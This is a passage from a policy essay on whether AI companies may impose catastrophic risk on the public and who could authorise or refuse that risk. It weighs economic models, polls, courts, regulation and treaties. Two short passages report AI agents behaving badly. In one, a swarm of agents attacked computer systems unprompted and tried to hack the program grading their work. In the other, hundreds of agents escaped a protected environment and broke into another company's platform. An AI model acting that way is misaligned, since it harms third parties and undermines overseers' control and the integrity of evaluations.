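Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Häggström answers that China's leaders are probably no keener than America's to destroy the world. This is a good reason to expect them to negotiate, but they might still misjudge the danger or break an agreement.

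The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to reach a deal. If China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. On this view, the argument that "others would build it anyway" may eventually justify going ahead, but only after a serious attempt to stop the others.

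### How much risk is wealth worth?

Developers can defend the risk more directly by pointing to AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who call for delay have to take such deaths into account.

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In an illustrative version of his model, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The society can stop using the AI at any time, and its income then stays at the level it has reached.

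It should continue as long as another year of growth is worth more than the danger. Let *c* be income, *u(c)* the well-being it brings and *u′(c)* the well-being from a little more income. If *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk, the society should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. Jones values a year of life at about six years' income today, so the society should start using AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less, so the left side rises until it reaches 10.

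How fast it rises depends on the utility function, the curve that relates income to well-being. Economists describe its shape with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | When to stop using AI | Income by then | Total risk of extinction accepted |
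|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4 percent |
| 3 | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 percent |

The growth rate and yearly danger are the same in every row. Changing only the assumption about how much people value extra money moves the acceptable risk from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 3. If *γ* is 2, even unlimited income would add only a sixth to today's well-being, so it could never justify an extinction risk above 1 in 7.

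Whether the risk is justified depends on what other people want from their lives, so a developer can't settle the question by measuring its AI model more carefully. A billionaire and a family without clean water may reasonably give different answers. Jones's economic model avoids this problem by assuming that a single planner chooses for everyone, but no company is in that position.

Longer lives are a stronger argument for accepting risk than more money is. Someone who is already rich may gain little from a second fortune, but would gain a lot from another fifty healthy years. Jones found that society could accept much more risk if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

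### Surgery for eight billion patients

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeded, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

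(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on how long people would live afterwards. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

These limits apply to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula is about nine years, which brings the risk down to 19 percent. After that, more people would die of ordinary causes during another year of waiting than the added safety would be expected to save. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best delay would be about four years, and the risk would fall to 3.4 percent.

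Bostrom's calculations usefully correct the taxi analogy, in which the passengers lose only five minutes by waiting, because many people would die during a long delay. But his own surgery analogy fails because a heart patient weighs the danger of an operation against the danger of their own disease, and can refuse. A company that launches superintelligence makes that choice for eight billion people, and if the launch fails, it kills the healthy along with the sick.

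Bostrom shows that these people have conflicting interests. An early launch may suit someone who is old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old has good reason to wait for better odds. Bostrom suggests that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. That is a serious moral argument, but accepting it means asking the young to bear a greater risk of death for the sake of the old, and AI developers should not make that decision alone.

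His paper also considers only people alive now, and leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. It allows for people refusing some gambles that would raise their average lifespan. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Adjusting for this reluctance lengthens the recommended delays without changing the general pattern.

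Even on its own terms, the paper gives developers less support than readers might infer from the 97 percent figure. Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. A company that cited him to justify a rushed deployment would be ignoring the advice about pausing. He also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, such as by driving research into secret or military projects.

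Selfishness can also distort developers' judgment of how much risk is acceptable. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival to accept even more. An executive who hopes to live for centuries may therefore accept more risk than is good for humanity, even if they are sincerely willing to share the danger.

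### Does using AI count as agreeing to the risk?

Some defenders of the companies point to how many people use AI. Most customers use chatbots by choice and keep coming back because they find them useful, even after years of public warnings from the people who built them. An elected official who wanted to know what the public thought of AI should not ignore this.

In a 2024 Vox article on whether AI companies need the public's permission, the journalist Sigal Samuel rejected the idea that using AI products amounts to consent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has accepted, at most, the known risks of that chatbot. They haven't agreed to let its maker spend their subscription fees on developing a superintelligence, just as an airline passenger hasn't agreed to the airline's plans for a new kind of aircraft.

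People may also use a product they would prefer nobody had. An employee whose colleagues all write reports with AI may have to do the same to keep up. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar pattern among American college students in 2023. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month while others kept it, but they would have paid about $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. They didn't want to be the only ones left out, but they would have preferred that nobody had the app.

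The argument fails for people who don't use AI, even though they bear the same risk of extinction as people who do. Users can't opt out of the risk either, because closing an account wouldn't protect them from a global catastrophe.

Widespread use does show that many people get something from AI. That supports the argument from benefits, and any fair public decision would have to give it weight.

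### Who has to prove that the danger is real?

A sceptic can reply that all of this assumes a danger nobody has demonstrated. If AI is about as likely to end the world as ordinary software is, its developers need no more permission than other software developers do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a careful version of this view in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory. There are no past cases of AI-caused extinction and no well-tested theory of it, so the published percentages are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need better grounds than guesses before they restrict what people may do.

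*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) offers a different reason for doubt. It describes a world in which 3,000 molecular biologists could each end civilization with an engineered disease. If a superintelligence is just one more actor with that power, and no more likely than the others to use it, it shortens civilization's median lifespan by only 28 days. That assumption would not hold for a superintelligence that ran as a million copies or had aims that conflicted with human survival.

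The sceptics are right that nobody can defend a precise figure. This undermines Häggström's double-digit estimate and, equally, any claim that the risk is below one in a million. When nobody knows the probability, whether developers can justify the risk depends on who has the burden of proof.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers, who create the risk, profit from it and hold most of the evidence. In other industries, a drug company must show that its product is safe enough before selling it, and British law puts a similar burden on the owners of chemical plants.

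But an unlimited burden of proof would block every new invention, because nobody can prove that an invention will never cause a disaster. The German court's test in the collider case is a sensible place to start. Once someone can explain coherently how a catastrophe would happen and point to supporting evidence, it seems fair to require the developer to respond.

Critics of AI can meet that condition better than the collider's critics could. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But he believes that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe, and says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that capable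 systems can pursue aims their developers never gave them, as critics fear, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

The heads of the leading companies would also find it hard to defend calling the danger negligible. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Häggström, Amodei put the chance of such an outcome at 10 to 25 percent that year. They may have changed their minds since, but anyone who has publicly called an activity a threat to everyone's life owes everyone an explanation before continuing it.

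It may be impossible to prove that a frontier model meets a limit as strict as the one Kent proposed for colliders. A more realistic standard would be to persuade competent reviewers who have no stake in the company. Anthropic's August report did not fully persuade METR.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer may weigh all these arguments honestly and conclude that its next model will do more good than harm. It still has a reason to distrust that conclusion if several other companies face the same choice. When any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to do so. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

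Suppose five developers can each release a model that would do more harm than good. Each studies it carefully and has only a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five decide correctly is 0.8 to the power of 5, or 33 percent, so there is a 67 percent chance that at least one releases it.

Requiring agreement from others makes a harmful release less likely. But if the developers are equally likely to misjudge a good model, the requirement also makes them more likely to block its release.

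| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may release | 67 percent | 0.03 percent |
| A majority must agree | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| All five must agree | 0.03 percent | 67 percent |

The last row is a small version of the veto dilemma. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a majority vote is clearly the best of the three rules. But a stricter rule makes more sense if releasing a harmful model could kill everyone, while blocking a good one only delays its benefits.

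In practice the developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar methods and tests. This makes the first figure in the table too high, but it also makes the majority's agreement less reassuring, since all five might overlook the same problem.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors in this position talk to each other, vote, or otherwise defer to what the group would decide. Even a company that insists on deciding alone should take the others' judgements into account. Suppose it starts out thinking a model is as likely to be beneficial as not, and that it and four rivals each independently judge such questions correctly 80% of the time. If the company then judges the model beneficial and all four rivals disagree, the odds are 64 to 1 that the company is wrong.

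Companies often lack this information because they keep their strongest models secret, along with their reasons for holding them back. Disagreement among their staff can partly substitute for it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, over fears that AI could cause human extinction. One resignation doesn't show that a company is wrong, but when someone who worked there disagrees with its leaders about whether to carry on, they should be less sure of their judgement.

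### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that serve its interests, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

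Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several leading moral philosophers. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that some of them want AI development to speed up. This breadth makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's view. But someone who wants faster progress presumably signed for a reason other than a high risk of extinction. The signatories share a distrust of a company that seeks great power in the name of the greater good, which is closer to an objection to domination than to an estimate of danger.

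The charge about safety pledges has a clear factual basis, since Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February. The charge of racing is harder to judge. A company that warns of a danger while contributing to it may be hypocritical, or it may be in George's position, doing the work because someone worse would otherwise do it. The statement gives no reason to reject Amodei's argument that Anthropic is in George's position.

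Amodei's second essay, published twelve days later, is the closest thing to an answer from Anthropic. In it, he denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits to many mistakes, but says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. The essay proposes laws that would limit how fast Anthropic and its rivals could advance. A company interested only in winning would be unlikely to want such laws.

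Critics who had welcomed Amodei's concern about speed were not fully persuaded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. This is a more demanding commitment than most companies have made, but it leaves the decision with people who have strong reasons not to reach that conclusion. One reason is that the share sale raised more than $81 billion from investors who expect the company to keep building.

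## What would give such a decision democratic authority?

On November 30, 2026, several heads of leading AI companies asked for limits on what their companies may build. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei published his outline for legislation that day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law.

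If developers shouldn't accept this risk alone, somebody else needs the power to refuse it, such as a regulator, a legislature, the public, a court or an international body. Each has a stronger claim to decide for everyone if it meets the four conditions for a collective decision: information, a real option to refuse, inclusion of the people exposed, and reversibility.

### Have technologists taken over a public decision?

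Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organizations have displaced democratic debate about how much risk to tolerate. They focus mainly on military AI, where they say governments have not agreed on limits, so technologists have substituted their own looser ones and justified them by citing an arms race with China. They appeal to Chauncey Starr, who thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risks and that experts in decision-making positions were a sign of an autocratic society.

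Frontier developers go beyond the role Starr described, because the same companies estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it. But the history of safety thresholds is less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. They say American thresholds came largely from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Five appointed commissioners adopted the safety goals for American reactors, and a working group of officials chose the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Starr himself recommended the same upper limit for nuclear power.

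Experts have therefore often proposed the number for acceptable risk. Officials outside the industry protected the public by adopting it, publishing their reasons, and answering to politicians who could overrule them. This standard is less demanding than full public deliberation, but frontier AI does not yet meet it either.

Khlaaf and Myers West also call existential risks from AI speculative, which many safety researchers would dispute. Their argument about who should decide doesn't depend on that claim. The judgements they want to return to the public include how seriously to take an uncertain danger.

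### A regulator that can block a model

Amodei's outline would give the US government the clearest power to refuse. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it found the risk to the public unacceptable.

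This would close a large gap in current American practice, which gives officials early access to a model only when a company plans to release it. A regulator with these powers could have examined Anthropic's Model 2 and ordered the company to stop using it. Officials would also know much more than voters do. But Amodei would share the most sensitive information only with regulators or independent evaluators, so the public would have to trust them to judge it well.

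The outline does not say how large a risk is unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but officials could follow it carefully and still have no agreed limit to apply.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen put it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Waiting makes the decision easier to reverse, because officials could withdraw a flawed model before it had influenced the next one. It would not help if the model escaped or somebody stole it during the wait.

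Opponents of delay object that people will die waiting for AI's benefits. Suppose AI will eventually prevent half of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, and a 90-day wait postpones all of that benefit by 90 days. The wait then results in 170,000 × 0.5 × 90, or about 7.7 million, deaths that AI would have prevented. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. On these assumptions, the wait saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 1 in 1,000. Ten such waits in a row would have to lower it by about 1 in 100 in total. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how much safer the extra time makes the models, which nobody has measured.

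### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan an obvious case. He argues that testing and risk assessments are fixed costs, so a large company with one family of models can afford them but businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

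Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but it would bankrupt one with $10 million. Congress could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few of them can build. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and remove the safeguards from, so exempting those models would leave some dangers unregulated.

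Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also suspects Amodei of writing rules that suit Anthropic, but wants the government to be more forceful. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. Karpf points out that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and can punish the bank. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking.

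The law in Amodei's November outline would address part of this by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators, but it would not remove the problem of pay. British nuclear regulation is a partial model. Nuclear companies pay fees that fund their regulator, but they can't choose their inspectors. An AI regulator could work the same way, and could bar its inspectors from joining a company they had recently inspected.

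Capture would weaken two of the four conditions, because a captured regulator might overlook bad news and would be slow to refuse. But a rule that benefits Anthropic isn't necessarily a bad one, since a careful company would find careful rules cheaper to follow. The better test is whether the regulator could stop Anthropic.

### A legislature that sets the tolerable risk

A regulator's authority is stronger when elected politicians have told it how much risk to allow. Congress could hold public hearings, choose a limit and change it later. Voters could remove members who chose badly.

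Congress could set the limit as a probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that the whole industry causes a global catastrophe. No developer could prove that it stayed within its share, but the limit would still force a public argument about the risk. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that last year Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That estimate covers more than extinction and isn't a yearly figure, but a company whose chief executive believed anything like it would struggle to claim that it met a limit of 1 in 10,000.

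Altman and Brockman suggest basing the limit on capability instead. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before their AI crossed the next capability threshold. This limit would be simpler to enforce, because officials can test what a model can do more easily than they can measure the chance of a disaster. But someone would still have to decide what counts as proof, and that would involve an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

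The main practical difficulty is speed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmaking to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can't vote on each new model at that pace. It could instead set the limit once, leave individual decisions to a regulator, and make the law expire after two years so that members have to vote on it again.

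Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised legislation. Stanton quotes two professors of public policy who disagree about its prospects. Steven Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy thinks Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction. She also says the midterm elections showed that voters are unhappy about AI. They probably are, but they did not vote on how much risk from AI they would accept.

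### Public buy-in and opinion polls

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

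Under the statement, developers would have to wait for public buy-in even if scientists were satisfied, so safety and legitimacy are separate requirements. But the statement doesn't define buy-in. A majority in an American opinion poll would be much easier to get than a yes vote in every country, and nobody has the job of deciding which would be enough.

Several polls suggest that the public has not given its support so far:

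| Poll | Sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to ban AI that is smarter than humans | 60 percent in favour |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April to May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80 percent for rules, 9 percent for speed |
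| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When developers should build superhuman AI, if ever | 64 percent chose "never" or "not until it is proven safe and controllable" |

Only 9 percent of the British respondents trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign against superintelligence, so the Gallup result is more neutral evidence, but it mixes extinction with everyday concerns such as data security. The 64 percent figure combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would welcome it once it was safe.

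Survey responses depend heavily on the wording and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares several groups' responses to the 2023 statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, whose full wording puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year.

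None of these polls measured the highest chance of catastrophe that people would accept, which a legislature would need to know. Even with that information, it would have to decide how to combine people's different answers. Suppose five people would accept chances of zero, zero, 1 in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 2 percent. The middle answer is 1 in a million, but the average is about 0.4 percent, more than 4,000 times higher. Choosing between the two is a political decision, and either choice would overrule the two people who would accept no risk.

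An opinion poll therefore falls far short of authorization. The pollster chooses the question, and respondents answer in minutes without hearing the evidence. They can't demand changes to a proposal, and nothing happens if they refuse. People may also vote differently from how they answer a survey, as the villagers of Wolfenschiessen did. Polls are more useful for rebutting a claim of public support. A developer can't plausibly say the public has accepted a fast race to superintelligence when most people tell pollsters they want rules or a delay.

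### Does the public know enough?

Defenders of expert decisions can point out that most people have never studied AI and that their views are easily changed. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a roughly hour-long event about the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 15 had known little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Soares gave the talk, and the audience had chosen to attend, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They do suggest how much the choice of speaker can influence newcomers.

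But expert opinion is divided too. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent, which implies that some gave very high figures. Experts also have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should bear for longer lives or higher incomes. If the public doesn't understand the technology, that is a good reason to inform it before it decides. It only weakly supports leaving the decision to the people who profit from the technology.

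### Citizens' assemblies and referendums

A citizens' assembly works like the randomly selected panels that Kyi and colleagues proposed for decisions about personal data, though an assembly usually only makes recommendations. It meets the information condition far better than a poll does, as long as neither the companies nor their critics choose all the speakers.

A citizens' assembly's power to refuse anything depends on what happens to its recommendations. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate policy proposals of 150 randomly chosen French citizens "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland's process on abortion worked better. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution, and 66.4 percent of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. This process combined the assembly's detailed study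 of the question with the voters' authority to decide it.

Under a similar procedure for AI, an assembly could draft the conditions for building superintelligence, which would then go to a national vote. Advertising and partisan loyalty would still distort the campaign, but every adult could take part, which none of the American proposals offers.

A vote would need to take place before the danger begins. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against starting a completed nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and the plant has never produced nuclear power. Refusing was expensive, but it could still prevent the danger because the owners could leave the reactor unfuelled. With frontier AI, a vote on releasing a finished model could come too late, because the danger may begin when the developer uses the model internally.

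A referendum also binds only the country that holds it. Austria's vote did not prevent its northern neighbour from building the Temelín nuclear plant near the Austrian border. For the 2021 UN climate summit, organizers tried to represent the whole world in an assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery. If a group that size matched the world's population, only about four members would be American. This makes the assembly more inclusive, but it could only advise, and no government had promised to follow its advice.

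### Courts

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They asked a judge to refuse the risk by stopping the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

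The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. An organization that brings such a case must show it has lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they diverted resources from other work to address the threat, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of loss.

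Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from AI companies. The complaint quotes warnings by several chief executives and describes a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and broke into another company's platform. It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

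A trial could meet the information condition better than a regulator working in private, because lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. An injunction would be a real refusal, and the judge could lift it if the companies made their systems safe. The trial would be weakest on inclusion, because four organizations chose themselves as plaintiffs and one judge would interpret a law that legislators wrote to regulate business practices, not to settle the future of AI. A defeat for the plaintiffs would not authorize the risk either. If the judge dismissed the case for a technical reason, as happened with the American collider lawsuit, nobody would have decided that the danger was acceptable.

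Anthropic's leaked draft bill would give judges a different role. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

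Going to court has the advantage that a judge hears both sides and gives reasons in public, whereas the administration has refused to release details of its current testing framework. But the word "imminent" would make many refusals impossible. If officials had good evidence that a model had a 2 percent chance of undermining human control within ten years, a judge might well find that the danger was not imminent, and by the time it was, an order to stop might not work.

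Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. He also considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after other safety advocates reacted angrily. Amodei's outline six weeks later went further. It would let the government block internal training and use through an administrative process, and it would require outside testers to hold official licences, whereas the draft would only have required them to register.

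Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which people sue the maker after they are injured, to a system of approvals. Liability has some strengths. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat unsafe because it lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't defend a careless practice by showing that its competitors did the same.

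Suing afterwards is a suitable remedy for harms such as a hacked database or a false report to the police. But it gives nobody the power to refuse a risk beforehand, and Kierans and colleagues note that the worst harms could exceed an industry's ability to pay. The threat of a lawsuit also cannot deter anyone from risking human extinction, the outcome that matters most here, because nobody would be left to sue.

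### An international body

Only an international process could include most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His call does not give anyone the power to refuse a model, and governments would have to negotiate that power.

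Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even though nobody knows how likely it is to cause extinction. They derive this duty from the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious and irreversible harm.

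The argument is useful against the sceptics' demand for proof because the duty arises before anyone can establish the probability. Its legal basis is less secure. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, and some governments deny that it binds them. A duty to reduce a risk also doesn't settle how much of the risk may remain, and it doesn't entitle one government to accept the remainder for people in other countries.

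Existing institutions show how hard it is to include everyone in a decision and also give them the power to refuse. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion, but the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind every country, but the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, can each veto its decisions.

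The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a more promising model. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it. A treaty on AI could use a similar voting rule to set limits on training, so that neither the countries with frontier developers nor the rest could decide alone.

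Such a treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories know the technology well, but they have no mandate from the public. Their request is valuable because it would make refusal possible, since no government is likely to stop its own companies for long if it can't tell whether the others have stopped. Trust has begun to improve slightly, and Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

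The live proposals differ greatly in who could say no:

| Proposal | Who could refuse | Who would have no direct say |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists or the public, by withholding support | Unclear, since it does not define the public |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody yet, though governments would gain the tools | People outside the participating countries |
| Amodei's outline | US officials, even before release | People outside the United States |
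| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge, if the harm is imminent | People outside the United States |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A California judge | Everyone except the parties |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Undecided until countries negotiate | People whose governments ignore them |

### Can one country accept a risk for the rest of the world?

Suppose Congress passed an excellent law, and an independent American regulator approved a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Only about 340,000 of the 8 million expected deaths would be American, so a regulator that counted only the people it answered to would ignore nearly all the harm.

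International law already gives other countries some claim to be consulted. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina before authorizing pulp mills on their shared river. But the court did not give Argentina a veto, and the mill already open kept running.

Countries have tried to refuse dangers from more distant sources. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the same court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and kept testing, then announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground. Being accountable to French voters gave the French government no authority over the people downwind.

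A defender of national decisions could reply that countries expose each other to risk all the time, through reactors near borders and aircraft overhead, and that if each needed permission from all the others, one government could block almost anything. This is a good answer for ordinary hazards, because most countries both impose and bear them. The risk from frontier AI is far more one-sided. Kenya has no company that could expose Americans to a comparable danger, so it gets nothing like the rough exchange of risks that makes traffic fair.

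Amodei also makes the more urgent reply that if one country holds back, another may make the decision instead. If the United States stopped and China did not, Americans would bear a risk that neither they nor most Chinese citizens had any power to refuse. Amodei would therefore combine domestic limits with controls on exporting chips to China, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft.

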